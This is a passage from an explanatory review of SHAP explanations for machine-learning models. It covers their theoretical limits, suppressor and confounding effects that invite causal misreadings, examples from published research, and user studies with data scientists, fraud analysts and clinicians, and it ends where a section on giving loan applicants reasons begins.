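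A defender of SHAP can reply that analysts usually know something about their model, and sometimes this is enough to determine how the output changes. Suppose an analyst knows that the output in the earlier example never changes by more than 1 per unit of x. The output is 0 at x = 0 and averages −1 over the points −1 and 1, so it must fall as fast as allowed in both directions. With this limit, the SHAP value is enough to show that the model is −|x| between −1 and 1. But if the SHAP value were 0.5, the output could again be rising or falling at 0. Bilodeau and colleagues note that a limit on steepness does not by itself solve the problem.

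In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how much a reader needs to know for an explanation to be informative. They start with all the models the reader considers possible that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group, measured by how well the group can fit random labels on random inputs. An explanation can therefore rule out some models and still be uninformative, if the remaining group is just as flexible.

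By this measure, SHAP values are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree with no limit on its depth. A case's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. A deep enough tree can fit any sample of other points with leaves small enough to avoid all those inputs, and still have the right average. The reader therefore learns nothing about how the tree treats other people.

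The same holds for generalised additive models whose curves are deep trees, even though SHAP recovers the exact height of each curve at the case being explained. If a curve can jump anywhere, its height at one point can't be used to predict its height at the next. "Uninformative" here therefore means uninformative only about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

SHAP values become informative if the reader knows that the tree's depth is below some limit and the test uses enough random points. But the proof uses only the sum of the SHAP values, which by completeness reveals the model's average output. It doesn't show that the individual values provide any further information.

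Gradients are likewise uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the slopes are limited and can't change too quickly. Günther and colleagues conclude that useful explanations of this kind for every case may exist only for simple models, though they present the general claim as a conjecture. They suggest that developers either disclose such limits or guarantee that an explanation stays nearly the same throughout a region around the case. They prove that such a guarantee makes gradients informative when the slopes are limited, but give no corresponding result for SHAP.

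For any model, an exact nonzero interventional SHAP value proves that the model responds to the feature somewhere, because a feature the model ignores completely has a value of zero. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because contributions can cancel. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about causal Shapley values. An auditor who finds a nonzero interventional value for an applicant's sex knows that the model uses it, but has to run the model with the sex changed to find out whether that would alter this applicant's result.

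## Reading SHAP values as causes in the world

A doctor who concludes from a SHAP value that smoking raised a patient's risk of lung disease is making two inferences. The first, from the SHAP value to the model, is that the predicted risk is higher because the record lists the patient as a smoker. The second, from the model to the world, is that smoking damages lungs. The impossibility theorems concern the first inference. Even when it is safe, as it usually is for a linear model, the second can be wrong.

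### A feature that only cancels noise

An instrument gives two readings, a and b. Reading a is a signal plus noise, and reading b is the noise alone. The signal and noise are independent and both average zero. A model that computes a − b predicts the signal perfectly. When the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, the readings are 5 and 2, and the interventional SHAP values are 5 for a and −2 for b. These values describe the model exactly, but b is unrelated to the signal, so someone who saw only b could do no better than guess the signal's average.

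If the signal is still 3 but the noise is −5, the readings are −2 for a and −5 for b. Their SHAP values are −2 and 5, so b can even look like the only reason the prediction is above average.

Statisticians call b a suppressor variable because it carries no information about the target by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of example and derive formulas for a version in which the noise in the two readings is only partly correlated. Both the interventional and the conditional value functions give the suppressor credit. In the example with readings of 5 and 2, suppose the signal and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread. A reading of a = 5 then suggests a signal of 2.5, and revealing b raises the expected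 output to 3. Revealing b first leaves it at 0. The conditional SHAP values are therefore 2.75 for a and 0.25 for b.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, where normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model therefore compares each patient's blood pressure with what is normal for their age. If normal blood pressure rises with age, a 75-year-old's age gets a negative SHAP value, as if ageing protected against the disease.

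A simpler model wouldn't prevent this mistake. In a − b, the coefficient of b is plainly −1, but reading it as a fact about the signal would be just as wrong. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a linear model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose.

Changing the model's input and changing the world also have different effects. If someone enters 3 instead of 2 for b, the output falls from 3 to 2. If the noise itself rises by 1, both readings rise and the output stays at 3. Neither change affects the signal. Causal Shapley values account for how the noise affects a, but they too explain the model's output and not the signal.

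Suppressors also complicate audits for discrimination. If a hiring test gave men a few extra points unrelated to their ability, an accurate model would subtract those points. Sex would then get a nonzero SHAP value, even though the model uses it to remove a bias. An auditor would have to study the data to learn what the model uses sex for.

Wilming and colleagues propose, as a minimum requirement, that a feature count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. One method meets this requirement in their example by measuring how each feature varies with the model's output. In the exact example, b gets zero because a − b equals the signal, which is independent of b. But the requirement is too strict when features interact. Suppose an outcome occurs when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and each condition holds half the time. Both conditions cause the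 outcome, but neither alone is associated with it, so both would count as unimportant. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear problems still need a clear definition of importance.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether suppression explains what attribution methods highlight in images. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photos. In the first version, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the photos of each animal had it, and in the third, none did. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

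Five attribution methods, including a SHAP approximation called Gradient SHAP, highlighted the watermark regardless of its role in training. The presence of a watermark in a test photo explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance that area received, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the animal during training explained at most 3%. The results resembled those of a simple edge-detection filter, so Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence matters more than suppression.

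The watermark slightly lowered the scores of networks trained without watermarks, so highlighting it may correctly show that it affected their output. But an analyst could not have used the highlighting to tell which networks had learned to rely on it. In this case, the attributions were a poor guide to what the networks had learned, even before anyone used them to draw conclusions about the world.

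### Confounding

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome, so the two vary together even if neither affects the other. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the shap project's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and other Microsoft researchers, warns about confounding. It simulates 10,000 customers and uses an XGBoost model to predict from eight features whether each will renew a subscription. Because the customers are simulated, the true effect of each feature is known. The table compares five of these effects with the trend in the SHAP values as the feature increases.

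| Feature | SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | rise | none | customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |
| Discount | fall | slightly positive | customers with less need for the product get larger discounts |
| Ad spend | rise | none | spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Sales calls | rise too little | positive | calls lead to other interactions, which take part of the credit |
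| Economy | rise | positive | it is independent of the other causes, so SHAP gets it right |

For bugs and discounts, the confounder is how much the customer needs the product, which the company can't measure. Encountering a bug actually makes renewal less likely. A manager who acted on the SHAP plot would add bugs and cut discounts, and both changes would lose customers.

The ad spend result is more dangerous because it looks plausible. The data include both usage and the time since the last upgrade, so ad spend has no hidden confounder. But XGBoost favours simple models, and ad spend summarises several real causes in one number, so the model can use it in their place. The company might discover the mistake only after spending more on advertising.

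The SHAP plots describe the XGBoost model, which can still be good at forecasting. Customers who report bugs are more likely to renew, and a finance department can use that fact to estimate next year's revenue without knowing why it is true. The forecast will fail only if the pattern changes, for example because the company starts giving discounts to different customers.

Features can also be consequences of the outcome, as chirping is a consequence of temperature in the cricket example. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a clinician who sees a sepsis warning with low blood pressure as the leading factor. The attribution shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading, not that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure. Sepsis may have lowered it, but the model could have learned to use the reading because of some other pattern in its training data.

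### In published research

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. SHAP appeared in 94% of them. They judged that 42.5% of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data, for example by writing that a variable with positive SHAP values has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the others. These figures include claims about associations as well as causes. They count unsupported inferences, some of which may have led to true conclusions.

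Medical papers contain similar claims. *Constructing a fall risk prediction model for hospitalized patients using machine learning* interprets its SHAP plot as showing that wheelchair use, earlier falls and hypnotics (sleeping pills), among other factors, "increase the risk of falls in hospitalized patients". Sleeping pills may well cause falls by making people drowsy. Wheelchair use is more likely to be a sign of frailty, and taking wheelchairs away would be unlikely to make patients safer. Readers cannot tell from the plot which factors cause falls and which are only signs of a higher risk.

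*SHAP-interpretable machine learning integrating exposures and multi-omics reveals immune alterations and biomarkers* aims to measure the "driving effects" of environment and lifestyle on regional patterns of lung cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). It lists smoking and particulate pollution as risk factors for both diseases, high temperature for COPD, and a diet low in fruit for lung cancer. Smoking causes both diseases, but researchers know this from decades of other evidence. The SHAP values show only that each exposure helps the model predict a region's disease pattern. That pattern could be due to income or something else that varies with the exposure across regions.

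*Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* makes a more technical mistake. It acknowledges that many of its predictors, such as poverty and crime, could be highly correlated, but argues that its ranking of contributing factors is "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" because SHAP averages over all orders of adding the features. The copied-column example contradicts this for both conditional and interventional values.

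Other papers warn against reading SHAP values as causes. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* found that a fall risk assessment was among the top predictors of heart attacks. The paper suggests that the model may have used the assessment as a stand-in for old age and frailty, and states that SHAP values can't show what causes a disease. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP value for embryo quality is not evidence that improving it would change the chance of a live birth. A review of cancer research, *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, cautions against taking SHAP's popularity as a sign of "mechanistic or causal validity".

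### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can measure how well SHAP recovers real relationships by simulating data from a known process. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They compared each ranking with the true weights, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

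Across 500 runs with independent features, the rank correlation for the top ten features stayed close to 1. In the other dataset, where the features were mildly correlated (median absolute correlation of about 0.20), the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 and was negative in some runs. These figures cover all four methods, not just SHAP.

Cickovic and Serafino take this as evidence that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, but they compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with the fitted models. If a random forest uses a feature that has no role in that process, a correct explanation of the forest should give that feature credit, so part of the disagreement may come from the models. Whatever its source, the disagreement is a reason not to treat the rankings as a list of what matters in the world.

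Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on 81 simulated datasets, using the most accurate model they could find for each. They got the true ranking by applying SHAP to the process that generated the data, so the rank correlation for a perfect model would have been 1, apart from estimation error. SHAP did well on average, but in the worst cases the correlation was only about 0.5.

Another test was whether a feature's SHAP value moved in the same direction as the true outcome when the feature changed. This is more careful than reading the direction of an effect from the sign of a single SHAP value. SHAP was usually right, but it was less reliable when the model was less accurate or the features were more strongly correlated.

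Even accurate models can give different explanations. In one dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models with accuracies within three percentage points. The same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. Across the datasets, SHAP rankings tended to be closer to the truth when the models agreed more, with a correlation of 0.79. For the direction of effects, the correlation was only 0.33.

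A researcher can therefore fit several good models and distrust any ranking that changes between them. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because good models can all share the same error. For example, any accurate model of the two instrument readings has to subtract b, and hidden product need would bias every model of the subscribers. Neither simulation tested the effect of hidden confounders, because the outcomes depended only on recorded features and random noise.

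### From attribution to evidence

For a model's explanation to show a causal effect, the feature has to be independent of the other features and of any hidden causes of the outcome. In the subscriber example, the economy meets this condition. Features rarely meet it naturally, but an experiment can make them independent. If the company gave out discounts by lottery, customers' need for the product would no longer affect who got a discount. A well-fitted model trained on the new data should then show that discounts help.

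Without an experiment, researchers have to make causal assumptions and state them. *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of research on brain disorders, describes the usual steps. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what, define the effect they want to measure and assess their assumptions. They then choose a suitable model and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

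Dillon and colleagues demonstrate one such method, double machine learning, on ad spend. One model predicts each customer's ad spend from the confounders, and another predicts renewal from the same confounders. The analyst then checks whether customers who received more advertising than predicted also renewed more than predicted. In the simulation, this check correctly found no evidence that they did (p = 0.85).

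The same method estimated a large negative effect for discounts, although the true effect is positive, because the data did not include product need. When a confounder is hidden, researchers need some source of randomness. They can run an experiment or, if they can't assign the treatment, randomly encourage some people to take it up. They can sometimes also compare people just above and just below a sharp cut-off, such as the revenue above which customers get a discount.

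Controlling for more features can make an estimate worse. In the instrument example, an analyst might control for a to find out whether b affects the signal. Among cases with the same a, a higher b always means a lower signal, so the analyst would find a strong negative effect that doesn't exist. Leaving a out gives the correct answer of zero. Dillon and colleagues tell analysts to control only for features that the feature of interest doesn't cause, which rules out a, because the noise recorded by b is part of a. But they also say that controlling for a feature is generally safer when the analyst is unsure, which would produce the wrong answer here.

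SHAP can still help researchers decide what to test. Wang and colleagues cite Zhang and Luo (2023), who used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method for measuring how a treatment's effect varies between cases. These estimates normally depend on the data including all the important confounders, so a hidden one could still bias them. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used SHAP to study how production settings were related to quality in semiconductor manufacturing, and went further by testing their hypotheses in a real application.

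SHAP can also reveal errors in the data, which requires no claim about causes. In the electronic health records study, some blood pressure medicines had high SHAP values in a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure. The researchers realised that some patients taking these medicines probably already had the condition but lacked a diagnosis code. After consulting clinicians, they removed these patients and retrained the model. Its score fell from 0.924 to 0.922 because those cases had been easier to predict.

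## Whether SHAP helps the people who use it

The researchers who spotted the misleading blood pressure medicines knew their subject and could consult clinicians, but many people who open a SHAP plot have neither advantage. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed that students could use feature contributions to predict a model's output, but people at work usually face a harder task. A data scientist has to notice that a model has learned something wrong, and a fraud analyst has to decide whether a particular alert is right.

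### Faults planted in the data

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a test. The test used a model trained on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at age 38, which was easy to see in a plot.

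Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model in a notebook. Five had SHAP plots of a boosted tree model, and six had a GAM with its own plots. The researchers asked about each problem in turn and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

| Problem | Form it took in the test | People who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | a model trained on 1994 incomes | 10 of 11 |
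| Too few examples | a request to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | the spike at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | two columns for education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | working hours grouped into wide ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |

People can doubt whether a model from 1994 still works without looking at a plot. On the four faults in the features themselves, the participants scored 11 out of a possible 44, even with generous marking. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, got the same result as SHAP and took the agreement as proof that nothing was wrong. SHAP had described the model correctly, but the model had learned from bad data. The same user reasoned that a publicly available tool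 "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and plots. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, 18% gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14% were neutral, so about two-thirds leaned towards using it.

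The scrambling changed only the explanation. The model was still about 90% accurate, so someone who judged it by accuracy had no reason to change their rating. But every group's data contained the planted faults, and few people mentioned any suspicion about them.

The survey also tested whether respondents understood the plots' axes. For plots that explained one prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% did so partly accurately. More than half didn't understand it at all, and many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. These figures combine SHAP and GAM users, so they don't measure how well people read SHAP plots alone. In the direct comparison, SHAP users read their plots less accurately than GAM users and found the work more tiring.

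Only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on the charts that rank features for the whole model. The shap package makes these charts by averaging absolute SHAP values over many cases. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls such rankings "makeshift" because methods that explain single predictions were not designed to give an overview of a model.

Experience helped. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

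### Finished plots and quick answers

The 2020 study had no group working without plots, so it couldn't show whether the plots helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They gave 119 practitioners a version of the same census data and five multiple-choice questions, such as which change to a person's features would flip the model's prediction. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

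| Tool | Average minutes on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 59.2% |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 44.2% |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard (interactive, with a GAM) | 3.3 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool (interactive, with SHAP) | 4.6 | 41.7% |

The scores with a tool are even worse than they look, because random guessing would have scored 40%. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two as correct. The participants probably weren't guessing, though. For each question, the researchers had written one wrong answer to match whatever stood out most in the plots, and many people chose it.

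Kaur and colleagues attribute the results to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. People with a finished plot took the first plausible reading. People without a finished plot were more likely to read documentation and write their own code. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder, but those tools only took more effort to use.

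The experiment compares people who received finished explanations with people who had to work for them. The group without a tool could look for explanations on their own, and hints pointed them to code for plotting features and to an explainer for their model, which some of them used. The result therefore doesn't show that SHAP values are worse than no information, but it is evidence against the idea that adding a SHAP plot to a report will make colleagues examine the model more carefully.

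### Experts, novices and a question about slopes

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists analyse data about the Titanic's passengers with SHAP plots available. Afterwards, the novices answered 81% of the questions correctly and the experts 74%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people. The scores can't show whether SHAP helped, because every participant had it.

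Novices based their whole understanding on the plots and made up stories to fit them, such as that passengers with expensive tickets survived because there were more lifeboats near them. Experts began with the data, formed their own hypotheses and used SHAP to check them, if they used it at all. One expert preferred to plot the distribution of ages directly. Another distrusted SHAP because the plots didn't explain what the numbers were: "right now I'm not sure if minus 0.86 is actually a slope".

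The SHAP score isn't a slope, and the expert was right to ask. Many of the misreadings in the 2020 survey came from people who never asked what the score was.

Some experts saw signs of bias in the plots and blamed SHAP, although the problem lay in the data or the model. Only two recognised that SHAP had given them a chance to find it. Their experience, like that of the people who noticed the spike at age 38 and the team who found the undiagnosed patients in their health records, shows that SHAP can help expose faults. These cases don't show how often it does so, or whether a simpler plot would have worked as well.

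Naqvi and colleagues also had trouble finding real data scientists. They first advertised on public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers threw out that round and recruited through trusted networks instead. Both of the earlier experiments recruited partly through social media and didn't interview their online participants. Chatbots were a smaller problem then, but some of those participants may also have exaggerated their experience.

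Practitioners are more positive. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, mostly feature attribution. About three-quarters said that the methods had helped moderately or significantly. But 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and 24% had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were. The data scientists who missed most of the planted faults were confident in their understanding, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a method works.

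Few researchers collect better evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a study with users. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers run such studies more often.

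### Is this alert correct?

Fraud departments often use a model to flag suspicious transactions and have people review them. A SHAP plot might help reviewers by showing that the model relied on something irrelevant, or by pointing to something they had missed. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy tested this idea in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), with 159 participants who knew the basics of explainable machine learning.

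In the first experiment, 102 students saw census records that a model had flagged as belonging to high earners and decided whether each flag was right. They judged ten records twice, first with only the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it.

A study may fail to find a statistically significant difference only because its sample was too small, so Weerts and colleagues also tested whether the two accuracies were within five percentage points of each other. They were, which makes this null result more informative than most. The students' ratings of mental effort were also practically the same.

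The design made it hard for SHAP to show a benefit. Some students may have stuck with their first answer when a record reappeared, and each record had only five features, so there was little to simplify. Weerts and colleagues had predicted that SHAP would save effort only when there were many features. In their second experiment, each person judged every record once and saw SHAP values for only half of the records. The researchers again found no significant benefit overall.

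The students did use the SHAP values. In their written reflections, they treated an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence for the flag. When it went against their intuition, they mentally adjusted the model's confidence score. One group thought a score was too low because SHAP showed that a capital gain had pulled it down, and they expected a capital gain to indicate high income. This is a sensible way to use SHAP, but it improves decisions only if the reader's intuition is more accurate than the model.

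### Fraud analysts and the choice of comparison

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether explanations helped fraud analysts in a real workplace, using real transactions and a model that was already in use. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the transaction data. In the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they also saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees.

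The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding an explanation to the score recovered part of the lost accuracy.

A vendor could therefore be right that explanations improve accuracy, and a critic could also be right that analysts do better without the model. The vendor's comparison is useful to a company that will show its analysts the score in any case. A company that hasn't decided whether to show the score needs the comparison with the data alone and an estimate of what the extra time costs.

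The order of the stages makes the results harder to interpret, since practice or tiredness could also have changed the analysts' accuracy. Half of the sampled transactions were fraudulent, whereas fraud is normally rare. An analyst who expects most flags to be false alarms might use a score differently.

The analysts liked LIME least, and Jesus and colleagues think this was because its explanations changed so little from case to case. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) supports this. It compares the features each method highlighted with those analysts considered important. On fraudulent transactions, SHAP scored 2.15 and LIME 2.05, a slight difference with overlapping margins of error. LIME also repeated the same feature more often, which makes it harder to tell fraud from ordinary purchases.

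Even a clear improvement from adding SHAP wouldn't prove that the SHAP values were responsible. Any chart may slow people down and make them look again at the data. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues designed a test for this in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They kept the three explanation methods and added, as a placebo, explanations from an improvised method that they expected to do worse. If analysts do just as well with the placebo, the content of the real explanations isn't helping. But the experiment involved only three professional analysts, so one person's habits could strongly affect the results.

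### Eight versions of SHAP

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published the largest of the fraud-related studies in April 2026. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people and compared eight ways of filling in absent features against a control with no explanation. The reviewers didn't know which version they were seeing, and the display always looked the same. It showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, and short written reasons, such as a person's high age. For each case, the reviewers decided whether there was a risk, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

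The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version to giving no explanation, while those for clarity compare it to the average explanation.

| Source of the values for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
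|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Anywhere in each feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Interventional, all from the same background example | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered inputs that reach a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Background examples with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

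No version reliably made the reviewers more accurate or faster. Filling in zeros made a typical decision take about 16% longer. The reviewers got faster as they worked through more cases, whichever version they saw.

However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The conditional version has an odds ratio of almost exactly 1, but its standard error of 0.19 implies a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 1.44. For someone who is right 70% of the time without an explanation, that means being right between 61% and 77% of the time with one. The result is compatible with either a useful improvement or a harmful decline. Weerts and colleagues had a simpler task and less realistic participants, but they could exclude a difference of more than five points.

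Confidence rose clearly for three versions: averages, conditional values and altered inputs. If half of the reviewers would report strong confidence without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61%. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too strong. All eight estimates are above 1, but two are so close that they could easily be noise. One of the two is for the interventional version that keeps each background example intact, which many users of the shap package get.

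Oliveira e Silva and colleagues think higher confidence with unchanged accuracy poses a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. The risk is plausible, because someone who feels surer of a decision is less likely to check it or ask a colleague. But the reviewers reported confidence in their own decisions, and the analysis doesn't separately count how often explanations led them to accept a wrong score. They were much less likely to be right when the model's score was far off, which could mean they followed the model or those cases were hard for everybody. A direct test would compare how often people overrule wrong advice with and without SHAP.

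The abstract mentions professional analysts, but only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. For each of the five datasets, most participants said they lacked knowledge of the field, though four of the datasets were public data on pregnancy risks, credit and income. Two-thirds of participants knew about Shapley values, so ignorance of the method can't fully explain the rise in confidence. The professionals were no more accurate than the rest, but a comparison based on five people is weak.

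Researchers who can't run a user study often score explanations automatically. For example, they remove features in order of importance and measure how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of the standard scores was associated with an increase in users' clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume that people prefer them. This may be partly because the display always showed four bars, even when one feature had nearly all the credit.

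The automatic scores can still be useful, but an explanation can be faithful to a model and hard to read, and higher confidence isn't a benefit if accuracy stays the same. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using them to debug explanations and testing separately with people. For clarity, they favour versions that fill in absent features from real data, but warn that conditional values can inflate confidence.

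### When a doctor finds the explanation odd

Doctors who see a risk score are in much the same position as the fraud analysts, but they may also want to use the explanation to decide on treatment. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue that SHAP can't reliably support even the more modest use of checking whether a model makes medical sense.

Researchers simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to diagnose kidney disease. In the simulation, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Age raises the risk of both kidney disease and going to hospital. Diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but the data don't record who has diabetes. The model was well calibrated on new patients, meaning its predicted risks matched how often the disease occurred, and it separated sick from healthy patients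 fairly well.

A doctor looking at the SHAP plot would nevertheless see three apparent errors: smoking hardly matters, older patients seem safer, and insulin seems dangerous. Each can be explained without the model being wrong. Smoking adds little predictive information once the model has a patient's blood pressure. Older people go to hospital for many reasons, so among hospital patients, the younger ones are more likely to have kidney disease. Insulin use is a proxy for the missing diabetes diagnosis.

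The students who adjusted the model's score whenever an explanation seemed odd would have made worse decisions in this hospital by discounting good predictions. A doctor could just as easily make the opposite error and trust a model that performs badly because its plot happens to match medical knowledge. Carriero and colleagues' simulation involved no doctors, so it shows how the check can fail but not how often doctors make either mistake.

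Studies of medical AI can also mislead if they measure whether doctors accept a model's advice. Suppose doctors working alone are right about 70% of patients, and a display persuades them to follow the model every time. Their accuracy will rise to 80% at a hospital where the model is right 80% of the time and fall to 60% at one where it is right 60% of the time, even if the display is meaningless. Acceptance goes up at both hospitals, so an experiment has to include cases where the model is wrong and record how often doctors reject its advice.

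Results for SHAP plots of patient records also don't automatically apply to heat maps of medical images. Carriero and colleagues mention Grad-CAM, a common method for making these maps, alongside SHAP and LIME. A SHAP plot of a patient's record names a quantity, such as blood pressure, and gives it a signed number, whereas a heat map marks an area of a scan and the doctor has to guess what the model detected there. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues likewise caution that their results may not apply to images or text.

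### Rudin's alternative

If people struggle to use explanations of complex models, one answer is to stop using those models in high-stakes settings. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in 2019. According to Kaur and colleagues, she opposes explaining models after the fact in such settings because the explanation may not faithfully represent what the model does. She would instead use a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, a points system or a GAM.

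The product of two features illustrates her concern, because it got the same SHAP values as a very different linear model. Anyone who reads the formula can tell which model they have. Carriero and colleagues add that explanations of complex models often leave out strong interactions for readability, although those interactions may be the reason for choosing a complex model.

For tabular data, the evidence favours Rudin over the usual reply that simple models predict less well. Jesus and colleagues make that reply, writing that simple models generally have "much lower predictive accuracy" than neural networks or tree ensembles, and that people treat complexity as a real limitation in only a few high-stakes tasks, such as credit scoring. But in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study, the GAM was right in about 90.7% of cases and the boosted trees that SHAP explained in about 90.4%. *Navigating the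 Rashomon Effect* (2025) also describes modern GAMs as competitive on tabular data, and Bordt and von Luxburg found only small losses on most of their datasets. A company with tabular data can train both kinds of model and compare them before deciding that it needs SHAP.

Another reply concerns models with no known interpretable version. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, say that interpretable models are preferable when they are feasible. But they accept that many modern models, such as large language models, fall into this group, and that explaining them afterwards is often the only option. Rudin's argument still applies to a loan or parole decision based on a table of facts about a person, but it is little help to someone who has to work with a language model.

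The hardest question for Rudin's position is whether people use readable models well. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which presents a neural-network version of a GAM, cites several encouraging studies, including one in which doctors could interpret GAMs. The 2020 survey is also encouraging, since people read GAM plots more accurately than SHAP plots. But the survey compared two software packages with different charts, so the charts may account for some of the difference.

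GAMs did less well in the later experiment. People with GAM plots did hardly better than people with SHAP plots, and both groups did far worse than the group with no tool. Even in the 2020 study, a GAM user looked at the artificial spike at age 38 and decided that it "makes sense".

Kaur and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which showing people how a model worked did not make them more willing to follow its predictions and could make them worse at noticing its mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. A readable model can also mislead people about causes, since one trained on Carriero and colleagues' simulated patients could still make insulin look harmful.

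A GAM removes one source of error because its curves are the model, so no separate explanation can misrepresent it. An auditor can see from the curves how the output changes when a feature changes, which a SHAP value can't show. The auditor still has to notice how many high earners are 38 and ask why.

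## Giving people reasons for decisions about them

An applicant who is refused a loan usually gets only a letter, without the model's curves that an auditor can read or the plots that a fraud analyst can question. In the United States, the lender must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Lenders can use SHAP values to choose those reasons.

### From a score to a main reason

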